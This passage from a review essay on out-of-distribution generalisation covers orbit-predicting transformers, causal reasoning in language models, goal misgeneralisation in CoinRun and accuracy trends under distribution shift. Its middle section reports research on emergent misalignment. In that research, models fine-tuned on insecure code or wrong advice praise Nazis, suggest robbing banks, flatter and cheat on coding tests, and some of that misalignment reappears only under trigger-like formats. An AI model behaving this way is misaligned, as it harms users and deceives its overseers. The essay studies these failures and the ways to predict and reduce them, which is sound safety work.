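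The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could hardly have inferred it from positions, whereas the comparison model received it directly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas did not include distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the board it reconstructed were frequently the same as on the real one. The model had kept enough information about the board for its original task, and training had put little pressure on it to keep more.

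*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the model had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

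This improved the predictions, but the model still mostly represented orbits as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues then limited how many past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws need only the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To see what each model represented, the researchers tested how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could reproduce physical quantities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model given two past positions scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. The model given a hundred scored about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. A model with a long record of the orbit can fit a curve to it and continue the curve, while one with only two points has to use something like the force.

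The model with the longer record also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Ordinary training on these data would therefore favour Kepler's method, just as it favours the symptom over the cause in the toxin example. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would cope better with truly unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Their simulations were also simpler than the originals, with a sun whose pull never varied. Finding the force in a model's activity doesn't prove the model uses it. Swapping the force from one orbit into another and checking the prediction, like the interchange interventions on sameness, would give better evidence.

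It seems that a model can predict accurately without learning the causal mechanism, and that design can make a model more likely to learn it. The video models that followed a ball's colour more closely than its speed also support the first point.

### Causal knowledge from text

Language models can learn about causes from what people write about them, which the orbit model could not do. A model can learn that smoking causes cancer from sentences that state it, without inferring it from data on smokers.

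In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", arguing that they mostly repeat what people have already found out about causes. On their account, text contains correlations between words that happen to describe causal facts, and a model that learns these correlations can often answer causal questions correctly. But it should fail on questions whose answers nobody has written down. Their argument draws on a general result that observational data almost never determine the effects of every intervention.

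In the same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued that a model can acquire a causal strategy even through passive learning. They trained agents to imitate an expert who experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. The agents only watched during training, but when allowed to act, they experimented for themselves and discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in their training data. The researchers also found that a language model could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

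The two positions are more compatible than they look. The agent only observes the expert's record, but the record contains interventions, so the result about observational data doesn't apply to it. Text contains many similar records, from clinical trial reports to accounts of what happened when someone unplugged a router. Zečević and colleagues make a good case that a model may be reciting when it gives a correct causal answer, but it doesn't follow that a model trained on text can only recite, especially if it can run its own experiments.

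Early test results depended heavily on whether the variables had familiar names. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for 97% of pairs of named variables, such as altitude and temperature. Zhijing Jin and colleagues instead gave 17 models descriptions of the correlations among abstract variables and asked which causal claims followed. The models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but accuracy fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. We would expect these results from models that recite causal facts, although all of the models tested are now old.

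Recent work has paid more attention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In the toxin example, a patient with X1 = 2 and Y = 3 must have had a noise of 1. If X1 had been 5, the noise would have stayed the same and Y would have been 6. The average effect of exposure alone would give 5. To answer a counterfactual question, a model therefore has to infer the circumstances of the case, change one thing, and work out the consequences.

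*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' difficulty with counterfactual questions to their training data, which mostly describe what did happen. From such data, a model can learn how outcomes vary under actual conditions but little about how they would vary under different ones. To answer well, it must both detect that the question has changed the conditions and reason consistently under the new ones. This explanation is plausible, and the difficulty resembles the trouble that earlier models had with arithmetic in base 9. But training data also contain many statements about what would have happened, in novels, court judgments and physics exercises, so how often a particular kind of counterfactual appears may matter more than whether any appear.

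*The Illusion of What If* (2026) also treats counterfactual questions as a point where language models fail at causal reasoning. *ACED-Bench* (2026) is closer to what Lampinen and colleagues studied, because it evaluates how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. An agent that can choose its own experiments isn't limited to the causal facts in its training text, but it must choose experiments that distinguish between causal models.

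## Along which relation does fine-tuned behaviour spread?

The failures described so far have been wrong answers. A trained system can also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose, and a language model can become harmful on subjects that were not in its fine-tuning data.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

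This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that earned reward. The researchers had specified the reward correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Going right is a shortcut, like relying on the background in Waterbirds, but it affects the agent's actions instead of an image's label.

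The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. So two parts of the same agent had generalised from the same rewards using different features.

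In a related maze game, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape, as it did in the video models.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Such changes depend on someone noticing that position and reward coincide. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward, and reports that it then generalised to the coin.

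### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The fine-tuned model's answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

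They also trained models on two control datasets.

| Training set | The user asks for | The assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Flawed code | About 20% |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Sound code | Almost none |
| Educational | Flawed code, for a legitimate reason such as teaching | Flawed code | Almost none |

The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly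 wrong advice.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A single reward for each wrong answer provides very little information about how to behave elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of general misalignment, which training strengthened.

### Same topic or same author?

Similarity of topic doesn't predict these results. A question about a wish is no closer in topic to flawed code than to sound code, but only fine-tuning on flawed code changed the answer. The educational set is even harder to explain by topic, because it changes only the reason for writing the same flawed code, and the misalignment mostly disappears.

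A shared source might explain both. Language models learn from text by many kinds of author, and what an author writes on one subject is evidence about what they would write on another. Suppose 1 author in 100 is malicious. A malicious author puts a flaw in half of their programs without mentioning it, and an ordinary author does so in 1 program in 100.

1. Before any examples, the odds that the author is malicious are 1 to 99.
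2. Each program with an unmentioned flaw multiplies the odds by 50, because a malicious author is 50 times as likely to write it. After two such programs, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of malice.
3. If the user asked for the flaw, either kind of author would supply it. The code is then no evidence of malice, and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation. In the version Wang and colleagues propose, the model learns many personas before fine-tuning. Strengthening a malicious persona makes the flawed code more probable and so lowers the loss, but the persona's other behaviour then also appears in answers to unrelated questions.

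The calculation left out careless programmers, who also write flawed code without mentioning it, so the account doesn't establish in advance that a model should shift towards malice instead of carelessness. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the Persona Selection Model, a general version of this account, also doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona can fully explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

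Some of the researchers from the original study also ran a set of experiments known as weird generalisation. According to a summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century bird names then acted as if it came from the 19th century in general. The behaviour spread by the period of the text rather than its subject. This is what we'd expect if the model generalises by source, but co-occurrence could also explain it, since old bird names occur near other old-fashioned language. The two explanations are hard to separate because a shared source is one of the main reasons that features of text occur together.

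### Looking for a persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for personas. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the activity of the original GPT-4o.

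The strongest of these was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data were bad and the model scored zero for misalignment.

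In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of them. The toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it produce more factual errors. Several of the other strong features seem to represent sarcasm, and different training sets raised different mixtures of features. A fine-tuned model may therefore draw on several kinds of character instead of switching to one.

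### Resemblance in the model's own terms

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread follows resemblance after all, if we measure resemblance inside the model. They averaged the original model's internal activity over the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 new prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning the model, they scored its answers to the new prompts for "evilness". Prompts closer to the average tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

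These figures are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be worse. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts also left more freedom in how to answer, which may partly explain the correlation.

Format also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also found little sign of a single direction for misalignment in the models' internal activity. In a model trained on medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

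They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. As further evidence, they told the original models to act evil and found that the correlation with distance was, on average, almost zero. But the correlation varied a lot, and in one of the four models it was as strong as after fine-tuning.

The resemblance account also doesn't explain why only the insecure dataset makes the model misaligned. The secure and insecure datasets use the same requests, so a new prompt is equally far from both, at least if one compares prompts the way Li and colleagues did. Distance can therefore help predict where misalignment will appear after bad training, but not which training is bad. The persona account addresses the second question, and the two accounts are compatible if a fine-tuned model takes on a persona more strongly in contexts like those it was trained in.

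Other explanations emphasise damage to the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues got a similar one from supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers in other personas. If the assistant still became harmful, that would mean a shift in persona can happen without this damage.

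The model's earlier training also matters. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier versions to later ones. The fine-tuning data alone cannot explain these differences, because it was the same for every version.

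### Stating the reason during training

If misalignment spreads because the training text suggests a malicious author, giving the model another explanation for the text should reduce the spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out in testing. Models trained this way on insecure code still learned to write it, but were much less misaligned elsewhere. A prompt describing the code's hidden errors also reduced misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed to do so.

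Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a result that fits this idea. In a toy setting, how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that instruction.

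The technique also reduced misalignment from an odder dataset, in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers were harmless, but training on them caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Anyone who explains misalignment in terms of malicious authors has to explain why unpopular tastes should count as evidence of malice.

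Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such remedies can hide the problem. When they retested the educational dataset on GPT-4.1, ordinary questions again produced almost no misaligned answers. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, mentioning a class to prepare for and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

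Mixing in harmless data had a similar result. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models became significantly misaligned after training on data that was half ordinary chat. Given the GPT-4o result, the other five may still be unsafe in some contexts.

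Further training on good examples is not a complete remedy either. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment on their test questions with about 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless chat examples and still found that 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the Python instruction present, about ten times the rate without it.

An inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger. In one test, the dataset included 90 harmless personal facts that all fitted Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same format as those examples. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most runs, but repeating the instruction in testing raised it to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could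 also bring the persona back, so the wording evidently mattered as well as the meaning.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how the training context affects the spread. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models on four behaviours, including flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, under 15 instructions. They then calculated the behaviour's rate under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. A large difference means the behaviour stayed in its training context.

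Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely, while behaviour learned under an unusual persona could stay with that persona. The difference correlated with how far the training instruction was from the default in the model's internal activity (0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). When the researchers first trained a "playful" persona to answer like the default assistant, flattery later learned under that persona spread much further, so the relationship is probably causal.

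They also tried penalising changes to a reference persona during training. In reinforcement learning, this cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, and the model still became more accurate. The result is promising, but the models had only 4 and 8 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes newer and larger models, such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, though with their reasoning mode switched off.

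### Forecasting the spread

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 1,000 confident but harmful answers about houseplants. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Where misaligned answers should appear |
|---|---|
| Likeness of topic | Questions about plants, and little else |
| Shared source | Unrelated questions too, but much less if the users had asked for harmful answers |
| Distance inside the original model | Mostly other requests for advice, and less often requests for code |
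| Damage to safety training | Wherever safety training had been holding back harmful answers |
| Distance from the default persona | Widely after training under an ordinary instruction, narrowly after training under an unusual one |

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters can predict such results before training. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. For each combination, the forecaster gave the probability that fine-tuning would make the failure clearly more common. The score was the chance that a case where this happened got a higher probability than a case where it didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

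Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers asked them directly for forecasts. A system built for the task scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. It used a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly the data pushed towards each failure. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how common each failure usually was and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand.

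The formula relied almost entirely on the dataset's general rating, which is its highest rating for any specific kind of failure, and much less on whether the data matched the failure being forecast. This favours the shared-source account over likeness of topic, though not decisively, because the general rating is itself one of the specific ones. The forecasts also covered only answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the same ratings to remove bad examples from real training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

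## Can failures on novel inputs be predicted in advance?

Chen and colleagues forecast the effects of fine-tuning from the dataset, before anyone had trained the model. Someone who already has a trained model can also test it on inputs where the candidate relations disagree, and use the results to forecast how it will do elsewhere:

1. List the relations that would give the right answers on the training data.
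2. Find or build inputs on which those relations give different answers.
3. Test the model on these inputs, and note which relation its answers follow and how often.
4. Estimate how common such inputs will be where people will use the model, and calculate its likely accuracy there.

The springs and the green circle illustrated the first three steps. The fourth also requires some knowledge of the new setting.

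### A wildlife classifier at a new site

Ecologists photograph passing animals with automatic cameras called camera traps and use image classifiers to name the species in each photograph. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a network trained on more than three million of these photographs from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy fell as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. The article comments on other researchers' experiments and doesn't identify the relation the network followed, but the procedure suggests a way to find out.

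A camera trap stays in one place, so its photographs all have nearly the same background. Several relations could therefore give the right answers in training:

- the likeness of the whole scene to earlier photographs from that camera
- the colour and texture of the fur
- the shape of the animal

A photograph of a coyote from a camera that had mostly photographed deer separates the first relation from the other two. An empty frame from that camera does too, because a classifier that answers "deer" must be relying on the background. Infra-red photographs taken at night contain no colour. Researchers can also cut out animals and paste them onto empty frames from other cameras, much as Sagawa and colleagues did to make Waterbirds.

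Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gets 97% of photographs right when the background and the animal suggest the same species, and 40% when they conflict. If a share s of the photographs at the new site contain a conflict, the forecast is

accuracy = 97% × (1 − s) + 40% × s.

This gives 91% if a tenth of the photographs contain a conflict and 51% if four-fifths do. It never gives less than 40%, so a measured accuracy of 36% would mean the list of relations was missing something, such as animals standing much closer to the camera. The forecast also assumes that the 97% and the 40% hold at the new site. The sparsity theorem needed a similar assumption about the features a rule uses.

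O'Shea-Wheller and Murray doubt that any test set can cover enough cases, because distance, angle, background and the presence of other species can combine in so many ways. They conclude that the only true evaluation is a test on data from the deployment, and they recommend online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled images. Such a test may need only a few images. Out of 20 photographs, a classifier with 97% accuracy should get about 19 right, and one with 36% accuracy about 7.

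A small sample misses some cases, however. A species that makes up 1% of the photographs will appear only about twice in a sample of 200, and a sample from June contains no snow. Tests built from a list of relations can cover these cases before they occur, so it makes sense to use both the sample and the tests.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers nearly always know a model's accuracy on familiar data, which is often a good guide to how the model will compare with others on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1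 and 97.7% about 2.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new collection made in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 |
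| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 |

A model on the line can still be less accurate on the shifted data. If a shift lowers every rescaled accuracy by 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy drops to 84%, and one with 84% drops to 50%. Finding the line also requires testing several models on the shifted data. The trend can therefore help people choose between models for a known shift, but it can't predict accuracy at a site where nobody has tested a model.

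The line also does not show which relation a model follows, because nearest-neighbour classifiers, which answer by resemblance to the training cases, fell on the same line as deep networks.

The trend was much weaker for some shifts, including one kind of image noise. The most worrying exception was a medical task in which models judged whether small patches of tissue contained a tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models that scored 95% on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on patches from a new hospital. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced this variation but didn't eliminate it.

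### When better models do worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same hospital data to study networks that others had already trained. They retrained only the last layer, thousands of times. In some runs, they trained 24 copies of the layer together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to rise with accuracy on familiar data up to a point and then fall.

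The researchers found inverse patterns, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They also showed how earlier studies could have missed these patterns. When they plotted only ordinary models trained for ten epochs and pooled the results from all the starting networks, the downward slope disappeared. The slope was clearest among the deliberately varied models, and the ordinary ones differed only slightly in familiar accuracy.

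A feature that helps in one place and misleads in another is enough to produce a downward slope, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy at a new site. In the toxin example, the predictor with the lower training error became the worse one once the symptom was noisy enough. A developer who always picks the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data may therefore discard the one that would do best at the new site.

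In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the upward trend is so common because the shift in most benchmarks doesn't make shortcuts harmful, so a model that relies on them still does well. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal this reliance, and show that the strong upward trend should then disappear. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes one such condition, that the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. To get better benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

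An upward trend can also hide failures within a single benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Such a search is likely to find some groups, but these were coherent in meaning and sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

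Despite these arguments, the original trend still has some use, because a benchmark with mild shifts is a reasonable stand-in for a site with mild shifts. But it is hard to know in advance whether a site's shifts will be mild, and a model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't indicate this.

### Do the parts combine consistently inside the model?

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) uses a different predictor, based on the model's internal activity. It borrows the idea of a homomorphism, a map that preserves how things combine. The logarithm is an example, because multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms. If a model handled "twice" consistently, one operation would turn its internal vector for "jump" into its vector for "jump twice", and would do the same for "walk". An and Du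 train a small operator to do this and call its average squared error the homomorphism error.

Researchers trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, with meaningless words inserted at random. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy on new and longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for words like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating this error to accuracy across noise levels had an R² of 0.73. Adding the homomorphism error to the training loss also improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

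This is weak evidence that the measure can forecast failures. The curve spans only about five percentage points, and An and Du fitted it after measuring the accuracies. Changing the number of layers had almost no effect on either quantity. The main models had just four layers, and all the experiments together took about half an hour on a laptop chip. An and Du leave open whether the measure would work for large language models.

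Another problem is that the published formula defines the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the version used for training, the operator receives both vectors, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, even if the model combined their meanings badly.

### Far from the data, but not unanswerable

Distance from the training data can warn of failure. Bonnasse-Gahot found that small image classifiers were more accurate close to their training examples, and Li and colleagues used distances measured inside a language model to help predict where misalignment would appear. Ilievski and colleagues say that methods based on stored examples cope well with shifts in the data if they have an adequate representation.

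An input can be close to the training data and still be unsafe. Turning one corner pixel from red to yellow barely changes a photograph, but it reverses the label given by the XOR rule. It can also be a mistake to treat a distant input as unsafe, because a rule can determine its answer.

Rocha and colleagues built the radial chirp as an example of this second mistake. The target is sin(x² + y²), which rises and falls like ripples around a stone dropped in a pond. Its value depends only on r, the distance from the centre. The 1,200 training points lie between r = 1 and r = 2.2, and the distant queries between r = 2.2 and r = 4.

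The sine repeats whenever r² increases by 2π, or about 6.28, so some distant queries have the same answer as points in the training range:

- At r = 2.9, r² is 8.41. Subtracting 6.28 leaves 2.13, the square of about 1.46. The answer is therefore the same as at r = 1.46, which is inside the training range.
- At r = 2.5, r² is 6.25. No whole number of repetitions connects this query to the training range, although it is closer to the training data than the first one.

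In all, 56.3% of the distant queries were like the first. The researchers compared two standard warning signs, distance to the nearest training point and disagreement among six separately trained networks.

| | Same answer as a point in the training range (56.3%) | No such point (43.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Average disagreement among the networks | 0.78 | 0.57 |
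| Error of the networks | 4.43 | 4.21 |

Both signs, distance and disagreement, were higher for the queries that the repetition determines. In random pairs with one query from each group, the determined query was more distant 69% of the time and produced more disagreement 67% of the time. The signs therefore had a moderate tendency to rank the queries backwards. The correct formula answered the determined queries to within rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁶.

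Distance would still have been a useful warning to someone relying on the networks, since they failed badly on both groups, with errors above 4 on a target that always lies between −1 and 1. But distance did not show whether the answer could be worked out at all.

The networks' disagreement was also only about a quarter of their error, so a user who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been far too confident. In Geekweek's Polish news report *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, Murray similarly warns that a wildlife classifier can work poorly and still produce conclusions that seem very certain.

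The claim that the training data determine 56.3% of the answers depends heavily on the formula. The training range covers only 0.61 of a cycle, so nothing in the data repeats. Rocha and colleagues used a formula-searching program whose permitted operations included sine. A learner with a different set of operations could fit the same points without predicting ripples beyond the training range.

### Reliable only where exact

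Rocha and colleagues use the chirp to argue more generally that a model generalises outside its training data only where it exactly computes the rule that generated the data. They count a computation as exact when it has the same structure as the rule. A computer squaring a number meets this standard despite its rounding error, but a ReLU network that fits x² with straight pieces does not, because it never squares its input.

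Many systems combine exact and fitted components. The researchers propose that an output of such a system inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. They tested this on the target 1/r², using networks that calculate r exactly from the coordinates and then apply a fitted function to it. The error was 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as on familiar data, but 4.88 at unseen distances, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

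A chain of fitted components can be less accurate than any one of them alone. If each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles whatever error it receives, the total can reach about 105. If each stage halves the error it receives, the total stays below 0.0002. Exact stages add no error of their own.

The path rule is convenient because a developer can apply it by inspecting a system's design before running any tests. A wildlife classifier might use a complete list of Norway's species to rule out zebras in photographs taken there, and this step would work at any Norwegian site. A fitted network would still choose among the remaining species. Because that network covers the whole path from the pixels to its ranking of species, a developer using the rule would expect possible failure at every new site but couldn't tell which sites would be bad. A list of candidate relations allows a more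 specific forecast.

### Can anyone check for exactness?

Nobody can write down the exact rule that maps pixels to the label "deer", so the thesis is hard to apply where people most need forecasts. For problems that a formula might describe, Rocha and colleagues look for signs of success in the training data. When the list of operations included sine, the correct formula fitted about thirty orders of magnitude better than the next distinct candidate.

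They then removed sine from the list. The program returned a wrong formula without any warning, and this formula was still clearly better than its rivals by the researchers' statistical criterion. But it fitted the data much less closely than the noise allowed, which was a sign that it was wrong. Clearly beating the rivals is therefore poor evidence that a formula is exact, and fitting the data down to the level of the noise is better evidence. Field measurements are usually noisy, though, and several formulas may fit them equally well. The next step is to collect data where those formulas give different predictions, as in the procedure for relations.

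It is also debatable whether approximate success counts against the thesis. Rocha and colleagues would consider it refuted if a fitted system agreed exactly with a rule that isn't made of straight pieces, without getting worse, on shifts chosen to make the system fail. They don't accept high accuracy on a particular shift as a refutation. They acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list other results that would refute the thesis, such as steady improvement on such rules as models or datasets grow.

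This standard is reasonable for a guarantee at any distance, but too strict for most uses. Newton's law of gravity doesn't account for a small part of the turning of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, yet engineers use it to send spacecraft to other planets. Rocha and colleagues require a match only with the mechanism "as the problem presents it", which works for a simulated problem with a known formula, but researchers studying nature have only measurements.

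An approximate model's errors can even be forecast. An ideal ReLU fit to x² between −2 and 2 is wrong by 0.01 at x = 2.1, by 1 at x = 3 and by 64 at x = 10. Someone who didn't know the curve but knew that its slope never changes by more than 2 per unit of x could have calculated these figures in advance as upper limits on the error. The AI weather models that beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat also made useful predictions without proof of an exact rule. The thesis therefore explains when a model is certain to be right more convincingly than it explains when a model will be good enough.

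### What is new to a model trained on the web?

New inputs are much harder to identify when a model has trained on a large part of the web than when it has trained on five springs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. Researchers might fine-tune a classifier on photographs from American cameras and test it on photographs from African ones, but zebras are not new to the classifier if its earlier training included photographs of them.

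The effect of pretraining depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models followed a different line from other models on photographs from new wildlife cameras, but the same line on satellite images. Pretraining did not make the results at the new hospital more predictable. Olawale Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

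Researchers have several ways to make an input more likely to be new, each with a drawback:

- They can invent facts, words or alphabets. The items are then new, but the pattern may be familiar.
- They can use material from after the model's training ended, although recent text often repeats older text.
- They can train a small model from scratch on data they control, as An and Du did. They then know what the model has seen, but a large model may behave differently.
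- They can search the training data, if it is public. An exact search misses paraphrases, and a loose one also removes inputs that are merely similar, as Pruthi and colleagues' stricter test may have done.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on images and text needed exponentially more examples of a concept for linear gains in accuracy on it. Under this pattern, how often a rare antelope appears in the training data is a better predictor of a model's accuracy on it than whether it appears at all.

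An input can also be new under one relation and not under another. The chirp query at r = 2.9 is far from every training point, but the repetition connects it to the training range. The sum of two random 30-digit numbers almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text, but a model that has learned to add column by column needs nothing new to compute it.

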